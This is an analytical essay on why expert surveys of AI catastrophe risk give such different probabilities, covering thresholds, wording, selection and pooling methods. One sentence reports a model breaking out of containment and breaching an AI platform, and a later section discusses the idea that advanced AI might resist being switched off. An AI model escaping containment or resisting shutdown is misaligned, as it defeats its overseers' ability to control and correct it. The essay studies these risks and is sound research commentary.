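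The experts agreed most about extreme ratings. The team counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and enough of them matched it exactly. This standard was met in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The difference is striking because only two ratings (4 and 5) are within a point of a median of 5, while three (2, 3 and 4) are within a point of a median of 3.

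### Problems with the severity scale

Level 4 of the scale stops at $10 billion in losses and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so no level covers an expected loss of $50 billion. One panellist asked which level to choose in that case. The gap appeared after a trial with six experts, when the team raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team considered adding a sixth level but decided it would make the survey harder without making it much more precise.

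Some panellists apparently read the $100 billion threshold as $20 billion a year for five years. Comments on fraud, cyberattacks and false information all use that figure, and each writer thinks the harm has already passed it. The comments are anonymous, so one person may have written them all. Anyone who reads the scale this way should give fraud close to a 100% chance of catastrophe, because to them it is already happening. Ninety-three people rated fraud, so each person who answered this way instead of putting nothing on level 5 would raise the average by about one percentage point. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, so one such answer would raise that average by about three points.

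The survey also didn't make clear what to compare the harm with. Another panellist asked whether it meant total harm or the difference from a world without AI. Criminals would commit some fraud anyway, so the answer could matter a great deal. A third pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, they would lose $100 billion in total. On the survey's scale this is a catastrophe, even if AI made society as a whole much richer.

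The bottom of the scale has the opposite problem. A single death, or a loss of $1 million anywhere in the world over five years, puts a risk on level 3. Several panellists gave the lower levels little or no weight because AI had already done more harm than that. For most global risks, only levels 3 to 5 are realistic, which helps explain why the top five means are within 0.05 of each other.

Level 5 awkwardly combines a million deaths with authoritarian lock-in, a form of rule that nobody can remove. Level 4 is at least as odd, because it includes both the authoritarian takeover of a country and an accident that kills 100 people.

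Experts had to use the highest level that applied, so a risk can reach level 5 through any of the ten areas. A risk with a 4% chance of catastrophe in each of five areas would have an overall chance of about 18% if those chances were independent. A risk that could cause catastrophe in many ways may therefore score higher than one with a single, more likely route.

The rule also means that a high figure does not necessarily involve mass death. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the study's figure of about 21% as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". But an expert could put points on level 5 because of financial losses alone. The experts did not separately estimate the chance of a million deaths, which must be lower than 21% unless every catastrophe they imagined was deadly.

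One of the 24 domains, "AI welfare and rights", concerns the possibility that AI systems could suffer, but all ten areas of harm cover only people, their property or the natural environment. The team told experts to adapt the human rights column for this domain, which many found difficult. One expert thought the risk was almost certainly nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, the total might be many times worse than all factory farming. No level on the scale fits that answer. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and warn against treating its low rating as a judgement that it is unimportant. They also say the study probably undercounts harm to animals.

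### Why the 18 figures don't give one chance of disaster

Having 18 domains at 10% or more doesn't mean that a catastrophe by 2030 is nearly certain, partly because the domains overlap. The team distinguishes "weapons and cyberattacks", which needs a human to use AI as a weapon, from "dangerous capabilities", which also covers accidents and AI systems acting against people's wishes. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed two million people, that would count as a catastrophe in both domains, and perhaps also in competitive dynamics and governance failure. Adding up the four probabilities would count the same deaths four times.

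The experts seem to have differed in how they rated risks that lead to other risks. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Slattery, one of the core team, describing competitive dynamics as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One panellist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to other harms. Another argued that lack of transparency does no significant harm to society by itself, and gave it only a small probability for its part in other risks.

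The other difficulty is that the risks may be correlated. For the top five domains alone, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5% if the catastrophes always happened together, about 63% if they were independent and 89.9% if they never coincided. Different groups of experts also rated each domain, so the five figures don't reflect one set of beliefs. Still, anybody who accepts the panel's 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities has to accept at least that chance of some AI catastrophe, as the survey defines it, by 2030.

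### How far to trust the probabilities

Saeri and colleagues wanted experts who could tell 24 technical risks apart, which general forecasters may not be able to do. They did not choose experts for calibration, which would mean that events an expert calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. They describe the results as a summary of what experts believe. They concede that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who have accurate records in forecasting tournaments. They also concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that asking them only about their own specialities could raise the figures further.

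If the experts exaggerated every risk by the same factor, the ranking would still be right but the probabilities would be too high. Halving every estimate would cut the number of risks above 10% from 18 to two (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks). But the exaggeration could easily differ between domains, which could change the ranking too. The 34 people who rated environmental harm had all claimed expertise in it, and there is no way to know whether they overstate their subject more than the 84 who rated weapons. Cybercrime estimates can be checked against past losses, while misalignment and power centralisation have no comparable record.

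The scale may also have affected the ranking. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts could picture a security disaster crossing the top threshold more easily than a gradual economic change. That would favour weapons over risks like inequality, even if both did equal harm.

The estimates are also about a year old. In July 2026, several months after the last round, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, an AI platform. The panel could not consider this when it rated dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues suggest surveying experts repeatedly as AI develops, which would show how much their estimates change after events like this.

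## Why do surveys give such different probabilities?

Saeri's panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% by 2030. Other groups' estimates of an AI disaster range from one in a million to 80%. Much of the gap arises because researchers asked about different events over different periods, though people often quote the figures side by side as if they were comparable.

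The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed threats to humanity in teams and tried to persuade each other. The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth wave, from May and June 2026.

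The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *FAQ*, by AI Impacts' lead researcher (Grace, 2025), defends the 2023 survey against its critics. The most worried group is 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival. They gave their estimates in February 2026.

| Who answered | When | Harm | By when | Condition | Result |
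|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: AI experts | June–Oct 2022 | Over 10% of humans die within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | 0.35% / 5% / 12% |
| Tournament: superforecasters | June–Oct 2022 | Over 10% of humans die within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | 0.01% / 0.73% / 2.13% |
| Tournament: AI experts | June–Oct 2022 | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | 0.02% / 1.1% / 3% |
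| Tournament: superforecasters | June–Oct 2022 | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | 0.0001% / 0.03% / 0.38% |
| AI Impacts: 2,778 AI researchers | Oct 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit, or 100 years | None | 5% or 10%, depending on the version |
| Delphi study: 272 experts | Sept–Nov 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or an equivalent | 2030 | No new safeguards | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% |
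| 59 AI safety leaders | Feb 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | None | 25% (mean 34%) |
| LEAP: experts | May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% |
| LEAP: experts | May–June 2026 | Over 10% of humans die within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Slow AI progress | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| LEAP: experts | May–June 2026 | Over 10% of humans die within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 1% / 5% / 10% |

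The results are medians, except for the Delphi study's, which are means.

### Threshold and horizon

Surveys give different probabilities partly because they ask about harms of different sizes. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) by 2050, the experts said 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. They therefore considered the larger catastrophe between 12 and 62 times less likely. Raising the threshold further makes less difference. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 3% to extinction, which is four times lower.

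Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, are also lower for more severe harm. The question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* had a combined forecast of 80% for a malfunction that causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The site's forecast for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by 2032 was 25%, according to a forecaster quoted in estimates by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024).

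The threshold also affects which risks rank highest. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the smaller disaster to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by people deliberately using AI as a weapon, which ranked level with transport accidents. The 62% figure is therefore a poor argument for funding work on engineered pathogens. In the tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

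The time horizon has a similarly large effect. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity to AI at 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100, which is 34 times as high. Most of that increase comes from the extra time, because the longer period lasts about 78 years and the shorter one about eight. But the experts also expected later years to be more dangerous, since their estimates work out to about 0.04% a year up to 2030 and 0.16% a year up to 2100. Saeri's survey stops in 2030, so it leaves out those later years.

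Panels give fairly similar probabilities when they are asked about the same threshold and time horizon. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the tournament's 2022 figures for 2030 and 2050 fall within the range that LEAP's experts gave four years later for slow and rapid progress. The tournament's figure for 2100 is 12%, just above the top of LEAP's range, which is 10%.

### Assumptions about AI progress and safeguards

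In LEAP's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. The chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 is more than twelve times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and the chances by 2050 and by 2100 are each five times as high. The median expert puts AI's share of all global catastrophic risk this century at roughly 30% in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one.

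Forecasts for fraud and other cybercrime depend much less on the speed of AI progress. The experts expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, about one and a half times as much. Two funders could accept all of these forecasts and still rank the risks differently, because a funder who expects rapid progress has more reason to put global catastrophes above fraud than one who expects slow progress.

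A forecast by one member of Samotsvety shows how much such an assumption can matter. The forecaster gave superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. They put the chance of AI causing a million deaths at 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it did not, which gives an overall chance of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. Somebody who accepted the 70% and 20% but gave superintelligence only a 5% chance would get 22.5%.

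Surveys also differ in what they assume about safeguards. Saeri and colleagues told their experts to assume no new safeguards, while LEAP's forecasters could account for any government action they expected. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This difference in assumptions probably explains a factor of about two between estimates. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to assume cost-effective safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics.

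### Wording

The largest known wording effect comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower (Bouchard, 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*).

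The format and the examples changed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. In a discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller for experts, most of whom already had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic replied that even a much weaker effect could lower the estimates a thousandfold.

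Grace doubts that the effect undermines the AI Impacts survey. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% would probably write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give numbers similar to, or slightly higher than, those given by researchers who have not. These points support the median reasonably well. They give less support to the low answers, and Grace concedes that many of the people who wrote 0% or 1% may have meant a tiny fraction of a percent.

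Smaller changes to a question can affect the answers a lot or hardly at all. AI Impacts randomly gave its respondents one of three versions of the extinction question. One had no time limit, another had a limit of 100 years, and the third asked only about humans failing to control AI. The median answer to each was 5% or 10%. But the median date for machines being able to do all human work differed by 69 years depending on whether the question asked about "tasks" or "occupations".

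People also understand "disempowerment" differently. One of the 59 safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, though they thought this might not make the future bad. Grace acknowledges it is unclear how much of the researchers' 5% is for literal extinction.

The definition of disaster can change how far apart two groups seem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%, so their estimates differed by a factor of almost 170. When the institute asked about more than 60% of humans dying within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, which differ by a factor of 32.

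### Predicted votes and probabilities

LEAP's first published results led to a dispute about what the numbers meant. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 28% would choose slow and 23% rapid. The institute's report presented these figures as the chances of slow and rapid progress.

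Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90%. Similarly, suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 60% likely. She expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. She should predict a vote share of 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%.

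Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, initially defended the presentation. The panel's later judgement was meant to stand in for the truth, which made it possible to reward good forecasts on a question with no objective answer. Murphy agreed to add that the scenarios were only the "best matching" ones. In early December 2025, Bouchard noted that the institute had gone further and reworded the result as a prediction about how panellists would vote.

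Bouchard also thought the slow scenario involved so much progress that it could raise people's expectations. Murphy replied that some participants believed AI had already reached that level. This is hard to settle without testing another set of scenarios, but Bouchard was right about the vote shares. The correction matters for the catastrophe forecasts too, because 28% and 23% are not probabilities and so can't be used to weight LEAP's figures for slow and rapid progress. They also leave out the 49% of votes that experts expected for moderate progress.

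### Who is invited and who replies

The safety leaders and the AI researchers answered almost the same question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the leaders' median was 25% and the researchers' was 5%. Some of the gap may reflect progress in AI during the more than two years between the surveys. Most of it probably comes from who was invited, because people seldom become leaders in AI safety unless they already think the danger is serious. The leaders' answers ranged from 5%, the same as the researchers' median, to 95%.

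Selection also affected the tournament. About 42% of its experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes a strong interest in AI risk. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%), but it is unclear whether the experts who left were more or less worried than those who stayed.

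AI Impacts surveyed a broader group, writing to everyone it could find who had published in six leading AI venues. It reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI ignored the invitation. The response rate is low enough that this could greatly skew the results. The half of respondents who gave a probability of 5% or more make up only about 7.5% of the people AI Impacts contacted.

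Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the survey mainly attracted people already interested in AI risk. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey asked about extinction. AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50, which gave unworried researchers a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because of the questions. The most persuasive evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they are very unlikely to have joined because of a strong interest in AI risk. People who never opened the email may still have been less worried, but this evidence makes a large bias unlikely.

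*Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" collected other objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, partly because some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without giving any mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Others were suspicious of its funding from effective altruists.

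Grace replied that the survey was worth doing because people often assume that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction. She said that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone. She accepted that the forecasts are unreliable and advised people to treat them as rough estimates. Dietterich would agree, since his main complaint was that most respondents had not carried out a careful risk analysis. The survey is good evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, but weak evidence that the true probability is near 5%.

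### Experts and superforecasters

In the tournament, AI experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction was about eight times as high. One possible reason is that the experts expected powerful AI sooner. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank from a factor of nine to a factor of six, so different expectations about timing explain some of it, but not most.

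The two groups have since moved closer on some questions. LEAP's superforecasters now give the 50-death event a higher probability than the experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030.

Forecasters' fields of expertise seem to affect their answers less than one might expect. In LEAP's first three waves, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on questions about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. But most of the questions were about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, so people who specialise in one danger, like the raters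 in Saeri's study, may still differ from others about it.

### Pooling the answers

A survey's headline probability also depends on how its organisers combine the answers. Suppose eight experts say 1% and two say 50%. The median is 1%, and the mean is (8 × 1 + 2 × 50) / 10 = 10.8%.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability p into odds of p / (1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the nth root for n people, and convert the result back into a probability. If eight people answer 1% and two answer 50%, their odds are 1/99 and 1 respectively. The tenth root of the product is (1/99)^0.8, or about 0.0253, which is a probability of about 2.5%.

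Samotsvety's six forecasters gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40% for an AI catastrophe, and the group published a combined figure of 9.7%.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 1%, two at 50% | 1% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| Samotsvety's six forecasters | 13% | 17.3% | 9.7% |

Which method is best depends on why the experts disagree. If each of the ten is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the mean, 10.8%. The median protects against careless or exaggerated answers, but it gives no weight to a worried minority, so it would still be 1% if the two pessimists said 99%. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to answers near zero. If one of the eight optimists said one in a billion instead of 1%, the geometric mean would fall from 2.5% to 0.5%, while the ordinary mean would barely change.

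Saeri and colleagues reported means and noted that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. If a minority gave very high figures, the medians would be lower than the means, and the study would seem less alarming compared with LEAP and the tournament. Among the safety leaders, the mean was about 1.4 times the median.

A pooled figure also hides how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. One Samotsvety forecaster said they went back and forth between 0.2% and 20%.

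### How accurate were the forecasters?

Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and its gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the Olympiad result 2.3%.

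This is a reason to be wary of the superforecasters' very low estimates of AI risk, but four outcomes are not much evidence, especially since anyone who expected fast AI progress in general would have done well on all of them. Experts did worse than superforecasters on some climate technology questions. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that continued existing trends.

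Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was not significantly correlated with their estimates of long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

The institute also tested participants on long-range questions by asking them to predict each other's forecasts, and rewarded those who did it best. The best predictors tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the best fifth (only five people) had a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. The superforecasters' advantage on this test came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and often discuss forecasts together. No one knows whether skill at predicting other people's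 forecasts carries over to predicting events decades ahead.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried others were. Karger's team suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. This is plausible and would also help explain why four months of discussion changed few minds. However, even without this bias, someone who thinks the danger will come from much more capable AI would make similar forecasts.

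### Do the Delphi figures agree with forecasting platforms?

Saeri and colleagues write that their panel's figures are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude" (a factor of ten). They cite a single Metaculus question, about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which stood at about 25% in 2024. Their highest figure is 21.5%, and their estimate for every domain stayed at 5% or more even with extra safeguards, so the claim is true for this question.

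That test is very easy to pass, though, because any figure from 2.5% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 25%. The events also differ: the death toll on Metaculus is a thousandth of the one in the Delphi study, while the financial loss is twice as large. Metaculus forecasters considered any kind of harm from AI by 2032, whereas the Delphi panel rated one domain at a time up to 2030.

LEAP allows a better comparison because its smaller disaster has the same financial threshold of $100 billion. Its experts gave the event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi study's 21.5% is close, but it should arguably be lower than LEAP's figure, since LEAP's event needs only 50 deaths and can come from any use of AI. Saeri's team also counted harms such as the collapse of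 democracy, which may explain why their figure is higher.

The claim of agreement is reasonable for disasters that are mainly financial, but has little support for disasters that kill millions. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2030, and its experts gave 0.35%. The Delphi figure is about 2,000 times the first estimate and 60 times the second. Saeri and colleagues point out that their threshold is much lower, a million deaths compared with 800 million. LEAP's experts gave roughly 16% for the smaller disaster by 2031, which is between 16 and 200 times their figures for losing a tenth of humanity by 2030. The difference in threshold could therefore account for the gap with the tournament's experts, but probably not for the whole gap with its superforecasters.

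### Does the disagreement change the ranking?

People who disagree about probabilities may still agree on priorities. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. If pessimists give higher estimates for every risk, they may still rank the risks in much the same order as other people do.

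The tournament's participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought extinction from AI far less likely than the experts did. But when the institute asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these threats, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar takes this to mean that they thought AI deserved less money than nuclear risk in total, but was getting too little at the time.

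## What do experts disagree about when they rank AI risks?

Two experts can agree on how likely a risk is and still rank it differently. One may care more about who gets hurt, or may distrust forecasts of things that have never happened. Probability surveys don't capture these differences, so some researchers have let people describe their worries in their own words or interviewed them about their reasons.

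### What 4,000 AI researchers worried about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. About 5% finished the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, mostly from people at universities and research organisations. The survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered.

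*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, treats researchers' answers as evidence of how they see the risks rather than as predictions. The team sorted the answers by hand after finding topic-modelling software unhelpful. One researcher divided a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and put each answer into up to three of them.

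| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

The table leaves out many of the smaller categories. Only about 126 people named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence.

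That inference goes too far. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, although the team did not define the term. The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team grouped answers, because it counted alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together, these categories and existential risk would make up between 4% and 12% of answers, depending on how much they overlap. "Malicious use" could include anything from a fake video to an engineered pathogen, so some of those answers may concern catastrophes too.

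Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The answers better support a weaker conclusion, that in 2024 more researchers worried mainly about how people use AI than about AI escaping control.

### Why open and closed questions give different lists

The UCL survey also showed researchers a list of possible harms, taken from a survey of the British public, and asked which ones AI could cause. Their top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When researchers wrote their own answers in a blank box, privacy got 4.0%, and security and fraud got about 1% each.

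People given a list can tick several harms, including some they might not have thought of themselves. The blank box asked for only one worry, so if cybercrime were everyone's second-biggest worry, nobody would write it in the box, even though they would all tick it on a list. But people can only tick what the list's designers included, and few designers would think of including hype.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, which produced the 5% median for extinction or something similarly bad, also asked about specific risks. The Decoder reports that respondents found disinformation and deepfakes particularly threatening. These findings are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about disinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as forecasters, which hides how uncertain and varied their views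 are. The objection is fair, but asking people for their single biggest worry also hides their second choices and how likely they think the harm is.

### Interviews about AI that builds AI

Most of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) had a very different priority. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, with people from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from leading universities. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one.

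In the UCL survey, the nearest category was the speed of AI development, with 1.6% of answers. The year between the two studies may explain some of this gap, but the choice of participants probably explains more. Field and colleagues found seven people through papers on automated research and related subjects, eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. They invited 182 people, and those who agreed spent 40 to 60 minutes discussing this one subject, so the interviews can't show how common the worry is among AI researchers.

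The interviews are useful mainly for the reasons participants gave. In 18 interviews, participants said that automated research would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six brought up concentration of power, since whoever automates research first might pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Because most of these participants worried about how automation would affect other risks, they would think a list that scores each risk only on its direct harm ranks automated research far too low.

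The participants disagreed about how close such automation is. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because such ideas are hard to recognise in advance. In a later article, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear answer expected existing trends to be enough. Yet 16 of the 25 participants expressed some doubt about runaway growth, so many were both worried and sceptical.

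Participants had several explanations for the split:

- People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies.
- Company researchers have watched their own systems repeatedly beat expectations.
- Companies need to impress investors and therefore have a reason to exaggerate.
- Academics risk their reputations, and one participant said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

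Others should move towards company researchers' view if those researchers are more worried because they see progress first, but should discount it if the reason is hype or self-selection. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, especially as they included only seven current employees of leading AI companies and nine academics. Field also identified the themes alone, and used an AI model to sort participants into camps.

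Concern within the companies extends beyond those seven people. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Investors' enthusiasm might explain why companies claim to be close to automating research, but it is a less obvious reason for their staff to ask for a way to slow it down.

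Many other researchers also want slower progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. We can infer little from this about which risk they would put first, because a researcher could want a slowdown to protect jobs, to limit disinformation or to prevent extinction. They may also be optimistic about AI. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and someone who believes that may still want the benefits to arrive more slowly.

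### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Perhaps experts disagree about catastrophe because some of them have never come across the arguments that AI could cause one. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) In the survey, 111 people, mostly academics, rated their familiarity with eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

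The experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a badly behaved system. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave an average of 1.29 to the claim that people can always turn AI off, compared with 2.93 for academics.

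However, the two camps overlapped on some questions. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They may think that these risks deserve serious work but less publicity than they get.

The least worried people were also the least familiar with safety concepts. One of these was instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Field writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of it. The detailed results suggest a higher figure, since 37% knew at least a little about it and the other 63% had either never heard of it or only heard the name.

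Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. This would make sense if unfamiliarity with those concepts caused the lack of concern, but the correlation between the two doesn't show that it did. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, know the vocabulary from their job and probably chose the job because they were worried. Most of them came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to. Somebody can also understand why a machine might resist being switched off without knowing the term "instrumental convergence". The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, but that doesn't show that unfamiliarity with machine learning causes worry about AI either.

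### Disagreements about facts

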